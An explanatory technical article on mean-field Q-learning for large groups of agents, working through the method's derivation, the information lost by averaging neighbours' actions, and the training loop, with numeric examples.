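# Mean-field Q-learning for many agents, and what is lost when agents respond to an averaged action

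## Why training many agents together is hard

Mean-field Q-learning trains large groups of software agents by trial and error. Each agent responds to the average of its neighbours' actions instead of tracking every neighbour separately. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for problems with too many participants for earlier methods, such as bots in online role-playing games or programs that bid against each other for advertising space. Averaging keeps the learning problem small, but it discards information about which agent did what, which some tasks need.

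### One agent

Mean-field Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards rather than from labelled examples. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

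The Q-function gives the expected total future reward, discounted in this way, of taking a given action in a given state. An agent that had the exact Q-function for the best policy would have nothing left to learn. It would look up the current state and take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan set out in 1992, starts from a rough guess at these values and corrects one of them after every step:

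$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the new state. The learning rate α sets the fraction of the gap between the old and new estimates that each update closes. Suppose a robot's table gives "forward" a value of 2.0 in its current state. The robot moves forward, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state where its best action has a value of 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate for "forward" is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, which is 1.7 above the old one. With α = 0.1, the robot closes a tenth of that gap, raising the value to 2.17 and leaving every other entry in the table unchanged.

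These small corrections lead to the right values if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often (Yang and Wang, 2020, *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*). The proof also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same while the agent learns, which is usually a harmless assumption with one agent.

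### Many agents and the joint action

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, all the agents act simultaneously. Their combined actions, called the joint action, and the current state determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state. Each agent has its own reward function, so the agents' interests may coincide, conflict, or be mixed. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, no agent knows the rules of the environment or the others' reward functions, but each observes the others' past actions and the rewards that followed.

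Yang and Wang give the example of two cars that meet at an intersection, where each can yield or rush. Rushing gives the highest reward if the other car yields, but causes a crash if the other car rushes too. A car therefore can't learn a single value for rushing, because the value depends on what the other car does. A correct Q-function must take the joint action of both cars as its input.

With two cars that means four entries per state, but the number grows quickly as agents are added. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have 9,765,625 (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*). Twenty have about 95 trillion, so an agent with 20 neighbours would need that many values for each of its own five actions in every state. At four bytes a value, the values for one action in one state would fill about 380 terabytes.

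Storage is a smaller problem than exploration, because a neural network can replace the table. The agents still have to try joint actions to learn their values, and Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that this can take a great deal of data as the number of agents rises. A simulator running a million steps a second would need three years to visit 95 trillion joint actions once each, and at the learning rate used above, one visit moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target.

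### Leaving the others out

The solution that needs the least computation is to drop the other agents from the Q-function. In independent Q-learning, each agent runs the single-agent update on its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Its table shrinks to five entries per state, however many agents there are.

What breaks is the assumption of an environment that stays the same. From the point of view of agent i, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after its own action is an average over everything the others might do, weighted by how likely their current policies make it:

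$$P_i^t(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)$$

The symbol a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the agents except i, and π with the index j for agent j's policy at time t. The rules of the world, P, stay fixed, but the policies change because the other agents are learning too. At the intersection, suppose a car that rushes receives 1 if the other yields and −10 if they crash. Against a car that rushes 5% of the time, rushing is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. If the other car comes to rush 30% of the time, the same action in the same state is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the first car's old estimate is now badly wrong, though it was correct when learned. When the first car corrects its estimate and starts yielding more, the other car's values change too.

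Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Yang and Wang describe a further difficulty with modern Q-learning, which stores past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. In a group of learning agents, much of that experience shows how the others behaved under policies they no longer follow.

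The theory for independent learners is correspondingly limited. As of 2017, according to *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017), researchers had shown that independent learning converges to an equilibrium only in certain two-player games, either zero-sum games or games where the players are partners. People use it anyway because it adapts easily and scales to any number of agents, as *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) acknowledges. Yang and Wang also acknowledge that it can be surprisingly powerful in practice.

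How well independent learning works seems to depend on the number of agents. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of 2 to 288 agents to reach a single goal on square grids from 8 to 32 cells wide, and counted a test run as a success only if every agent arrived. On small, sparsely filled grids, the agents succeeded and their learning was stable. As the grid filled up, the success rate fell sharply towards zero, and at any given density, larger grids did worse. Yamaguchi attributes this fall to the drift in the formula above.

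The experiment alone doesn't quite establish that conclusion. A few hundred agents heading for one cell face a harder task than two agents do, whatever their learning rule, and these agents were independent only in a loose sense because they all shared one network. One of Yamaguchi's own checks is more informative. Each agent's input included a label identifying that agent. Without the label, the learning errors became small and steady, but the agents didn't learn to coordinate either, so a stable learning target is not sufficient for coordination.

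### Solving for an equilibrium

The opposite approach keeps every agent in the Q-function and works out what they will all do. The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The intersection has two equilibria in which each car's choice is fixed. Either the first car rushes and the second yields, or the reverse. Every stochastic game of this kind has at least one equilibrium in policies that stay the same over time.

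Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman published in 2003, puts this idea inside the Q-learning update. The single-agent rule looks at the next state and takes the value of the best action there. A group has no single best action, so Nash Q-learning treats the agents' current Q-values in the next state as the payoffs of a one-off game, solves that game for an equilibrium, and uses what each agent would receive in it:

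$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s'),\dots,Q_n(s')\big)\big]$$

The bold **a** is the joint action. With only one agent the formula turns back into ordinary Q-learning.

This gives the learning a definite target, and there is a proof that it gets there, but the proof requires restrictive conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that either every one-off game that comes up in training must have a joint action that gives all agents their highest payoff at once, or every one must have a saddle point, an equilibrium where no agent is worse off if the others deviate. The agents must also keep using the same kind of equilibrium throughout. The intersection meets neither of the two alternative conditions. Each car does best when it rushes and the other yields, so no outcome is best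 for both, and the car that rushes is hurt if the other deviates and rushes too. The intersection also has two equilibria, so if each car updates its values on the assumption that the other will yield, they are planning for different futures and the learning can diverge.

The procedure also needs a lot of information and computation. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* notes that it implicitly requires access to the full set of joint actions and to the other agents' rewards. It must also solve a game at every update, and finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two players. Garrido-Merchán places the problem in a class widely believed to have no efficient general algorithm. Nor does the procedure shrink the table over joint actions. Yang and colleagues write that such methods can handle only a handful of agents.

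### One average neighbour

Independent Q-learning leaves out too much because it ignores the other agents' actions. Nash Q-learning accounts for all of them but becomes impractical with many agents. Yang and colleagues looked for a compromise and found one in mean-field theory, which physicists use to model magnets.

Physicists describe a magnet with the Ising model, a lattice of spins that each point up or down and tend to line up with the spins next to them. Even a five-by-five lattice has 2²⁵ arrangements, about 33.6 million, so calculating how likely a spin is to point up by going through them all becomes impractical as the lattice grows. Mean-field theory treats each spin as if only the average pull of the others acted on it, which reduces a problem of many interacting bodies to one body and an average. Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to learning agents. Their method replaces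 an agent's neighbourhood, the set of other agents whose actions it takes into account, with one imaginary neighbour that acts as they do on average.

To average actions one has to write them as numbers. The usual way is one-hot encoding: a list with one place for each possible action, holding a 1 in the place of the chosen action and 0 everywhere else. With the three actions left, stay and right, "left" becomes (1, 0, 0), "stay" becomes (0, 1, 0) and "right" becomes (0, 0, 1). Suppose an agent has four neighbours, and two of them go left, one stays and one goes right. The mean action is

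$$\bar a = \tfrac14\big[(1,0,0)+(1,0,0)+(0,1,0)+(0,0,1)\big] = (0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$$

The mean action is the share of neighbours that chose each action. In mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q), an agent's Q-function takes only the state, the agent's own action and this mean action. Yang and colleagues derive this form by assuming that an agent's value splits into one term per neighbour, and then approximating those terms.

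Averaging the neighbours' actions reduces the number of cases an agent must distinguish, because the mean action depends only on how many neighbours chose each option. With 20 neighbours and five actions, there are far fewer possible sets of counts than combinations of individual choices.

| Neighbours, with five actions each | Joint actions of the neighbours | Possible mean actions |
|---|---|---|
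| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |

With the mean action, an agent with 20 neighbours needs a table of 53,130 values per state if each agent has five actions. If a neural network replaces the table, the mean action adds five numbers to its input, whereas the one-hot actions of 20 neighbours would add 100. The mean action still takes five numbers when neighbours join or leave.

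Averaging neighbours' actions can discard information an agent needs. For example, an agent may stand on a line between two neighbours. If the left neighbour steps left and the right neighbour steps right, the agent gains room on both sides. If they swap moves, they close in on it. The mean action is half left and half right in both cases, so MF-Q gives the agent the same value for moving unless the state reveals which way each neighbour is about to move.

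Mean-field Q-learning differs from two older theories with similar names, mean-field games and mean-field control. Lasry and Lions, and independently Caines, Huang and Malhamé, introduced mean-field games, which *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) describes as a framework for very large numbers of agents that interact symmetrically. The theory lets the number of agents go to infinity, so that no single agent affects the crowd, and looks for an equilibrium between one selfish agent and the crowd. Mean-field control takes the same limit but has a single planner choose a policy for everybody. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference with a choice between two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost equals the fraction of drivers on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, at a cost of 1 each. A planner would split them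 evenly, at an average cost of 0.75.

MF-Q doesn't take the limit of infinitely many agents. It averages the actions, not the states, of a finite set of actual neighbours, so Garrido-Merchán calls it "a modelling choice rather than a limit theorem". Under suitable conditions, a policy from a mean-field game comes within an error of order 1/√n of an equilibrium when n real agents use it. Ignoring a constant that depends on the problem, that error is about 0.32 for ten agents and 0.01 for ten thousand. A large population doesn't by itself give MF-Q the same guarantee.

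## Judging whether an average of the neighbours' actions says enough

Whether a mean action is enough depends on how the neighbours' actions affect an agent's rewards, and anyone who knows the reward function can work much of this out before training. Yang and colleagues assume that the Q-function splits into one term per neighbour, then use a Taylor expansion to get from those terms to an average. Their error analysis covers the expansion, but the information is lost earlier, when they assume the split.

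### From pairs to an average

The pairwise factorisation is the assumption that agent i's Q-value for a joint action **a** is the average of separate terms, one for each of its N neighbours:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac1N\sum_{k}Q_i(s,a_i,a_k)$$

Each term on the right depends on the state, the agent's own action and the action of one neighbour k. The first two stay fixed throughout the derivation, so q(aₖ) can stand for the term.

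Each neighbour's one-hot action equals the mean action plus a deviation, aₖ = ā + δₖ. The earlier four neighbours had a mean action of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Their deviations are (0.5, −0.25, −0.25) for each of the two that go left, (−0.5, 0.75, −0.25) for the one that stays and (−0.5, −0.25, 0.75) for the one that goes right. The four deviations sum to zero in every component, as deviations from an average always do.

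Taylor's theorem then expresses the value of q at a neighbour's action through its value, slope and curvature near the mean action:

$$q(a_k)=q(\bar a)+\nabla q(\bar a)\cdot\delta_k+\tfrac12\,R_k,\qquad R_k=\delta_k^{\top}\,\nabla^2 q(\xi_k)\,\delta_k$$

The gradient ∇q collects the slopes of q in each direction, and the matrix ∇²q holds its second derivatives, which measure curvature. The point ξₖ lies somewhere between ā and aₖ. Averaging over the neighbours gives

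$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=q(\bar a)+\nabla q(\bar a)\cdot\Big[\frac1N\sum_k\delta_k\Big]+\frac1{2N}\sum_k R_k$$

Every neighbour's expansion is around the same point, ā, so they all share one gradient. The first-order terms add up to that gradient times the sum of the deviations, which is zero. This leaves q(ā), the value of facing one imaginary neighbour who plays the mean action, plus half the average of the remainders Rₖ. MF-Q keeps only q(ā).

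To limit what this throws away, Yang and colleagues assume that q is M-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. The curvature in any direction then lies between −M and M, so the size of Rₖ is at most M times the squared length of δₖ. If neighbour k chose action m, whose share is āₘ, that squared length is

$$\|\delta_k\|^2=1-2\bar a_m+\sum_l\bar a_l^2\;\le\;2(1-\bar a_m)\;\le\;2$$

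The first inequality holds because shares that add up to 1 have squares that add up to at most 1. Each remainder therefore lies between −2M and 2M. (The printed proof leaves out the squares on the lengths and has an equals sign where the first inequality belongs, but the bound is correct.) The error in the Q-value is half the average remainder, so its size is at most M.

A little more algebra tightens this. The squared deviations average out to 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so

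$$\Big|Q_i(s,\mathbf a)-q(\bar a)\Big|\le\frac M2\Big(1-\sum_l\bar a_l^2\Big)$$

For the four neighbours above, the limit is 0.3125M. It is zero when all the neighbours take the same action and largest when they spread evenly over the available actions, reaching 0.4M if there are five. Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, likewise relate the error to how far the neighbours deviate from their mean.

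The limit doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders behave like small random fluctuations around zero and tend to cancel when the neighbours are alike. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that mean-field theory handles fluctuations badly when there are few interactions, because one agent's switch can change the average drastically if there are only two neighbours. If q is bowl-shaped, such as M/2 times the squared length of its input, every remainder is positive, so none cancel and the error equals the limit above however many neighbours there are.

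### Why averaging can be exact

The bowl is a less serious problem for the method than it looks, because it comes from an optional choice of how to define q between the one-hot points. With discrete actions, the game fixes the value of q only at those points, where a neighbour went left, stayed or went right. It doesn't determine q at a mixture such as half left, a quarter stay and a quarter right, because no neighbour ever plays one. The Taylor expansion needs a smooth function that fills in those gaps, and M measures the curvature of whichever function we choose.

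Yang and colleagues don't make the argument that follows, though they do mention linear functions as an example of smooth ones. Fill in the gaps with straight lines, so that the value at any mixture is the average of the values at the pure actions, weighted by their shares:

$$q(x)=\sum_m x_m\,q(e_m)$$

Here eₘ is the one-hot vector for action m. This function agrees with the original at every real action and has no curvature, so M = 0 and every remainder is zero. Its average over neighbours therefore equals its value at the mean action. The same result follows without calculus, because summing one term per neighbour gives the same total as summing one term per action, weighted by how many neighbours chose it.

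Suppose a neighbour that goes left is worth 2 to the agent, one that stays is worth 0 and one that goes right is worth −1. If two go left, one stays and one goes right, the pair terms average (2 + 2 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The linear function gives the same value at the mean action (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), since 1 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.75. A function that squares the shares before weighting them also matches the pair terms at every pure action, but at this mean action it gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. The error of 0.3125 comes entirely from the squaring.

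Economists have used the exact version for a long time. In a population game, each player in a large crowd chooses an action, and the payoff depends on the share of the crowd choosing each action. If players meet in random pairs, a player's expected payoff is a linear function of those shares, as Osawa (2026) sets out in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*. In one of Osawa's examples, two players each get 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If a share x of the crowd plays the first action, its expected payoff is 2x and the second action's is 1 − x, so a player needs to know only x about the crowd. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) covers a finite group in which each agent meets every other agent once. The average payoff is again linear in the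 shares, after a small correction to exclude the agent itself.

MF-Q can take advantage of this because it trains its network directly on mean actions. The network doesn't have to infer the value of a mixture from the values at pure actions, so it can learn the straight line between them. When actions are truly continuous, however, a steering angle halfway between two others is a real action with its own value, so the curvature is part of the game and the remainders are real errors.

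### What the pairwise factorisation assumes

If averaging is exact once the Q-function splits into pairs, any loss must come from the split. The formula makes several assumptions at once.

When a value is an average of pair terms, one for each neighbour, the effect of one neighbour's action can't depend on what another neighbour does. For example, an agent might earn 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours presses a button, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 when neither presses, so the term for a neighbour that doesn't press must be 0. One press must give an average of 1, so the term for a neighbour that presses must be 2. Two presses then give an average of 2, but the true reward is 0. With two actions and the same pair function for every neighbour, the average is always linear in the number of neighbours choosing one of the actions, whereas this reward rises and then falls.

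Mean-field Q-learning treats neighbours as equal and interchangeable, giving each the same weight, 1/N, and the same function q. The Taylor expansion doesn't need equal weights. Ma and colleagues keep the split into pairs but weight the neighbours differently, and the Taylor argument still holds because the deviations from a weighted average also have a weighted sum of zero. The assumption of equal influence fails most clearly when neighbours are on different sides. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* gives the example of two competing teams, where an agent may need to treat allies and enemies differently, but an ally's attack and an enemy's attack contribute equally to a single average.

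*Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) proves that a mean field can approximate a cooperating group well even when agents influence each other to different degrees, provided that the reward is affine (a linear function plus a constant). The weights each agent gives must also add up to 1, as must the weights it receives. The proof doesn't cover other forms of reward.

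Mean-field Q-learning leaves out agents outside the neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues justify this by arguing that neighbourhoods overlap, so any two agents still affect each other through a chain of neighbours. That argument covers influence that has time to spread, but not a reward that already depends on a distant agent at the current step. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show this with a firm of four workers, each linked to two of the others. A worker can act for itself, for the group, or for a balance of the two, and part of the reward depends on what all four do. If that part is computed separately for each linked pair, the best plan found earns 12 in total. If it is computed from all four workers together, a different plan earns 13.

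In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues tested how much can be expressed by sums of terms that each involve only a few agents. They trained small neural networks on one-shot games, using 100,000 randomly chosen joint actions each. Some of the networks add up one term for every pair of agents. These networks ranked the joint actions almost perfectly in a game where six agents choose between two actions and earn more the more evenly they split.

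The networks failed on a game adapted from a puzzle called the Platonia dilemma. Each of six agents either sends a telegram or stays idle, and the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends and nothing otherwise. All of the networks, including those with terms for groups of three, overvalued the joint action in which nobody sends.

Looking at one agent's choice shows why. Only the pairs that include the agent affect that choice, and for each of its actions, "send" and "idle", their combined value is a straight line in the number of other senders. The table compares the true rewards with the best-fitting lines when all 64 joint actions are equally common. Castellini and colleagues don't give this calculation.

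| Other agents sending | True reward for sending | True reward for idling | Fitted value of sending | Fitted value of idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.125 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 2.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

When nobody else sends, the agent ought to send, but the fitted value of idling is much higher. Over random joint actions, idling is rewarded much more often than sending, because it is rewarded whenever exactly one of the five others sends. The fitted lines are straight, so they can't capture the exception when nobody else sends. In the splitting game, the lines also fit the rewards badly. An agent whose five teammates have all taken the other action has a fitted value of 3, but its true reward is 1. The two lines still cross in the right place, so the agent always joins the smaller group, which is the right action.

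### What a network can learn beyond pairs

MF-Q can learn a nonlinear relationship between the mean action and value, because its Q-function is usually a neural network. A network that takes the mean action as input can handle the telegram game. With five other agents, the share of senders is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the network can learn a separate value for each.

The mean action can be enough when agents are anonymous, meaning that only the number of agents taking each action matters, not which agents they are. If that holds for both the rewards and the movement from state to state, the Q-function depends on the others only through the count vector, which lists how many agents chose each action. When the neighbourhood always has N members, the mean action is the count vector divided by N, so no information is lost. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient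 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state that any function unchanged by reordering its inputs is a function of the share of inputs taking each value. They also show that such a function extends to every possible mixture without becoming any steeper, which matters because a network's input can take any value.

So MF-Q can represent much more than its derivation justifies. If the neighbourhood is fixed and includes every agent that matters, MF-Q can represent any anonymous reward, even one that doesn't split into pairwise terms. He and colleagues criticise the pairwise factorisation as a source of significant error, which is a fair criticism of the derivation. But in their experiments with larger firms, agents using the mean action found the best policy when the neighbourhood covered the whole firm.

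A network may fail to learn a function even if it can represent it. In the original telegram puzzle with 20 people, each person's best choice flips when the number of others sending goes from zero to one. That changes the mean action by only 1/19. Useful examples are also rare, because if all 20 choose at random, exactly one telegram goes out about once in 52,000 tries. A network will usually smooth over a spike that narrow and may well end up close to the straight-line answer.

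### What the mean action leaves out

Unless the neighbourhood is fixed and anonymous, averaging the neighbours' actions can lose several kinds of information, and the fix depends on which kind is lost.

The most obvious information lost by averaging is which neighbour took which action, as in the earlier example of two neighbours who swap moves. This loss is harmless when the neighbours are identical drivers on one road, but it does a lot of harm when one of them is a goalkeeper.

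The average also separates each action from the state of the agent that took it. If two of an agent's four neighbours attack, the mean action is the same whether the attackers are standing next to it or out of reach. The Q-function also takes the state as an input, which may include every agent's position but doesn't identify which of them attacked. Theories of mean-field games often avoid this by averaging state and action together. In the game that Yardim and He construct, for example, the crowd is represented by the share of agents in each combination of state and action, so "nearby and attacking" has its own entry.

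Averaging turns counts of the neighbours' actions into shares, which loses the number of neighbours. If lifting a crate takes three helpers, half of four neighbours is too few and half of eight is enough, but the mean action is the same in both cases. Neighbourhoods change size when agents move or die, as they do in the battle game Yang and colleagues used as a test. Adding the number of neighbours as an input would fix this.

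The mean action is also undefined when none of an agent's neighbours act, and it leaves out idle neighbours when only some do. Shan Yang (2026) discusses this problem in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, with traffic and computer scheduling as examples of settings where agents act at different times. Using each idle agent's last action instead introduces a bias that doesn't shrink as the group grows. Yang sets three requirements for any summary of a crowd: it must exist at every step, it must not grow with the number of agents, and it must contain enough to determine each agent's reward and next state. The share of agents in each observed situation meets all three when the agents are interchangeable. It exists at every step because even an idle agent is in some situation. Adding "no action" to the one-hot encoding would be simpler, but it wouldn't show what the idle agents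 are in the middle of doing.

Averaging keeps only part of the information about how neighbours act in combination. The mean action at a single step shows how many neighbours went left together, but not which ones. An average over many steps loses even the count at each step. For example, if two neighbours each go left half the time, the long-run average is one half whether they always move together or always move apart. An agent that needs both of them on the same side would want to know which of these is happening.

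### An agent between two neighbours

A variant of the earlier example of an agent between two neighbours, with invented rewards, shows how much these losses can reduce an agent's reward. The agent steps left or right, and each neighbour either yields or advances. The agent earns 1 if the neighbour on the side it steps towards yields, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose exactly one neighbour yields each time, the left and the right equally often. An agent that sees both neighbours steps towards the one that yields and earns 1 every time. An agent that sees only the mean action sees "half yield, half advance" every time, so it can only guess and earns 0.5 on average, the same as an agent that sees nothing.

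More training or a larger network wouldn't help, because a function can't give two different outputs for the same input. The reward for stepping left depends on the left neighbour alone, so the reward splits into separate terms with no interaction between the neighbours. The average fails because the left neighbour's term is a different function from the right neighbour's, which means the neighbours aren't interchangeable.

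In an example published by Subramanian and colleagues, an agent with four neighbours chooses to spin up or down. It earns 2 for matching its left and top neighbours and loses 2 for matching its right and bottom ones. If the left and top neighbours spin up and the other two spin down, the agent should spin up. In the reverse arrangement it should spin down. Two of the four neighbours spin up in both arrangements, so the mean action is the same, and an agent that sees only the mean can't tell which way to spin.

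Subramanian and colleagues follow learning over three rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, showing the agent the first arrangement twice and then its reverse. The value of spinning up rises to 0.2 and then to 0.38. The agent therefore spins up again in the third round, loses 2, and the value drops to 0.142. An agent that keeps one average for each pair of neighbours gets all three rounds right. If the arrangements kept coming in that two-to-one proportion, the best policy for an agent that sees only the mean action would be to always spin up, earning 2/3 a round on average. An agent that sees everything would earn 2.

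### The value of the discarded information

These comparisons all follow one pattern, and a formula can capture it. Fix a state s, and let the neighbours' actions a₋ᵢ vary as their policies make them vary. The value of the discarded information is the expected best Q-value given the neighbours' full actions, minus the expected best Q-value given only the mean:

$$\Delta(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a_i}Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a_i}\mathbb E\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\mid\bar a\big]\Big]$$

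In the first term, the agent sees what every neighbour does and then picks its best action. In the second, it sees only the mean action ā. It averages its Q-values over all the arrangements of neighbours' actions that could produce ā, weighting each by how likely it is, and picks the action with the highest average.

The difference Δ(s) is never negative, because an agent that sees every neighbour's action can always ignore the details and act on the average. For any mean action and any single action b, the best action in each arrangement is worth at least as much as b, so the average of the best values is at least the average value of b. One such b is the action that an agent with only the mean would choose. Averaging over all the mean actions that occur therefore gives Δ(s) ≥ 0.

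Δ(s) is zero when, for each mean action that can occur, some single action is best against every arrangement of the neighbours' actions that produces that mean. If this holds, the Q-values may vary a great deal between these arrangements and Δ(s) will still be zero.

Δ depends on how the neighbours behave as well as on the rewards. The table applies the formula to the agent between two neighbours, with the same reward rule throughout.

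| How the neighbours behave | Sees both neighbours | Sees only the mean | Value of the discarded information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one yields, either side equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each yields half the time, independently | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each yields 90% of the time, independently | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Both yield or both advance, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If each neighbour yields independently with probability p, the loss is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the neighbours become more predictable. This complicates testing, because neighbours change their behaviour as they learn, so the loss may be large early in training and small at the end, or the reverse.

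Yardim and He use a cruder measure, β, that doesn't depend on how the agents behave. It is the largest gap, over all agents and arrangements, between an agent's actual reward and its reward in a perfectly symmetric version of the game, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the left-right example, if the summary contains only actions, a mixed pair of neighbours gives a symmetric reward of 0.5 and an actual reward of 0 or 1, so β = 0.5. In a one-step game, Δ can't exceed 2β, because replacing the actual rewards with symmetric ones shifts each of its two terms by at most β. A small β therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when β is large.

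The formula assumes that the agent can see its neighbours' current actions when it chooses, but in practice the agent has to work from their previous actions or from a prediction. The formula also holds the neighbours' policies fixed, and extra information may do harm once they can respond. At the intersection, a driver who is known to be unable to see the other car may well get through first, because the other driver has little choice but to yield. A positive Δ therefore means that one agent would gain from seeing more if the others carried on as before, but a whole group trained with more information may not end up better off.

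### Questions to ask about a reward function

Someone with a reward function and a proposed neighbourhood can check most of this on paper or with a few calls to a simulator.

1. If two neighbours trade actions and nothing else changes, does the agent's reward change? If it does, the game isn't anonymous, and a plain average has lost something.

2. Does it matter where a neighbour was when it acted? If so, an average over actions alone will mix up near and far attackers, however much detail the state contains about positions.

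3. If the neighbourhood doubles in size and the shares stay the same, does the reward change? Thresholds such as "three helpers" are the usual reason. This is harmless if the neighbourhood never changes size.

4. Can an agent outside the neighbourhood change the reward at this step? Rewards that depend on a total over the whole group almost always fail here, unless the neighbourhood is the whole group.

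5. What does the reward look like when plotted against the share of neighbours choosing an action? A straight line is safe. A gentle curve is something that a network can learn, but errors in the shares then start to matter. Osawa shows that agents who estimate the shares from a small sample tend to overrate actions whose payoffs curve upwards and underrate those whose payoffs curve downwards. A narrow spike, as in the telegram game, needs a test on a small version first.

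6. Does every neighbour act at every step? If not, someone has to decide what an idle neighbour contributes to the average before training starts.

7. Where an earlier answer was bad, does the agent's best action change, or only the size of its reward? To find out, fix a state, draw many joint actions from policies the neighbours might plausibly follow, and group the draws by their mean action. If the same action comes out best in nearly every draw within a group, Δ is close to zero in that state and the average is good enough there.

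## Running mean-field Q-learning step by step

If a reward function passes these checks, or comes close enough to be worth trying, training can begin. Mean-field Q-learning repeats one loop thousands of times. In each pass, the agents act while the program records what happens, and then the program trains their Q-networks on a random sample of the records.

### The loop

Yang and colleagues give each agent i a Q-network with weights φ, a slowly changing copy of it with weights φ̂, and a starting value for the mean action. Each round goes as follows.

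1. Each agent chooses an action. It feeds the state s and the mean action from the previous step, ā_prev, into its Q-network, which returns a value for each action. The Boltzmann policy turns the values into probabilities, and the agent draws an action from them:

   $$\pi_i(a\mid s,\bar a_{\text{prev}})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_i(s,a,\bar a_{\text{prev}})\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\beta\,Q_i(s,b,\bar a_{\text{prev}})\big)}$$

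   At β = 0 every action is equally likely. With a large β the agent almost always takes the best-valued one.

2. For each agent, the program averages the one-hot actions that the N neighbours have just chosen:

   $$\bar a_i=\frac1N\sum_k a_k$$

3. All the agents act at once. The environment returns a reward rᵢ to each of them and moves to the next state s′.

4. The program stores the state, the joint action, the rewards, the next state and the new mean actions as one record in a replay buffer.

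5. Each agent draws a batch of K records from the buffer and computes a target value for each, using the slow copy of its network:

   $$y=r_i+\gamma\,v_i(s'),\qquad v_i(s')=\sum_a\hat\pi_i(a\mid s',\bar a_i)\,\hat Q_i(s',a,\bar a_i)$$

6. Each agent adjusts the weights φ to shrink the average squared gap between its Q-values and the targets:

   $$L(\phi)=\frac1K\sum\big(y-Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\big)^2$$

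7. The slow copy moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the main network:

   $$\hat\phi\leftarrow\tau\,\phi+(1-\tau)\,\hat\phi$$

The record in step 4 holds the new mean action, not the older one that the agents responded to in step 1. Each reward is therefore stored with the mean of the neighbours' actions that helped to produce it. This makes old records more useful than in independent Q-learning, because a record from early in training still correctly shows what the agent earned when its neighbours acted that way, even if they rarely do now.

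The target in step 5 uses v, the average value of the next actions weighted by how often the agent would choose them, while ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.95, and the agent has two actions in the next state, worth 2 and 1. With β = 1, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time, so v is 1.73 and the target is 2.64. Ordinary Q-learning would give 2.9. The mean-field target approaches the ordinary one as β grows.

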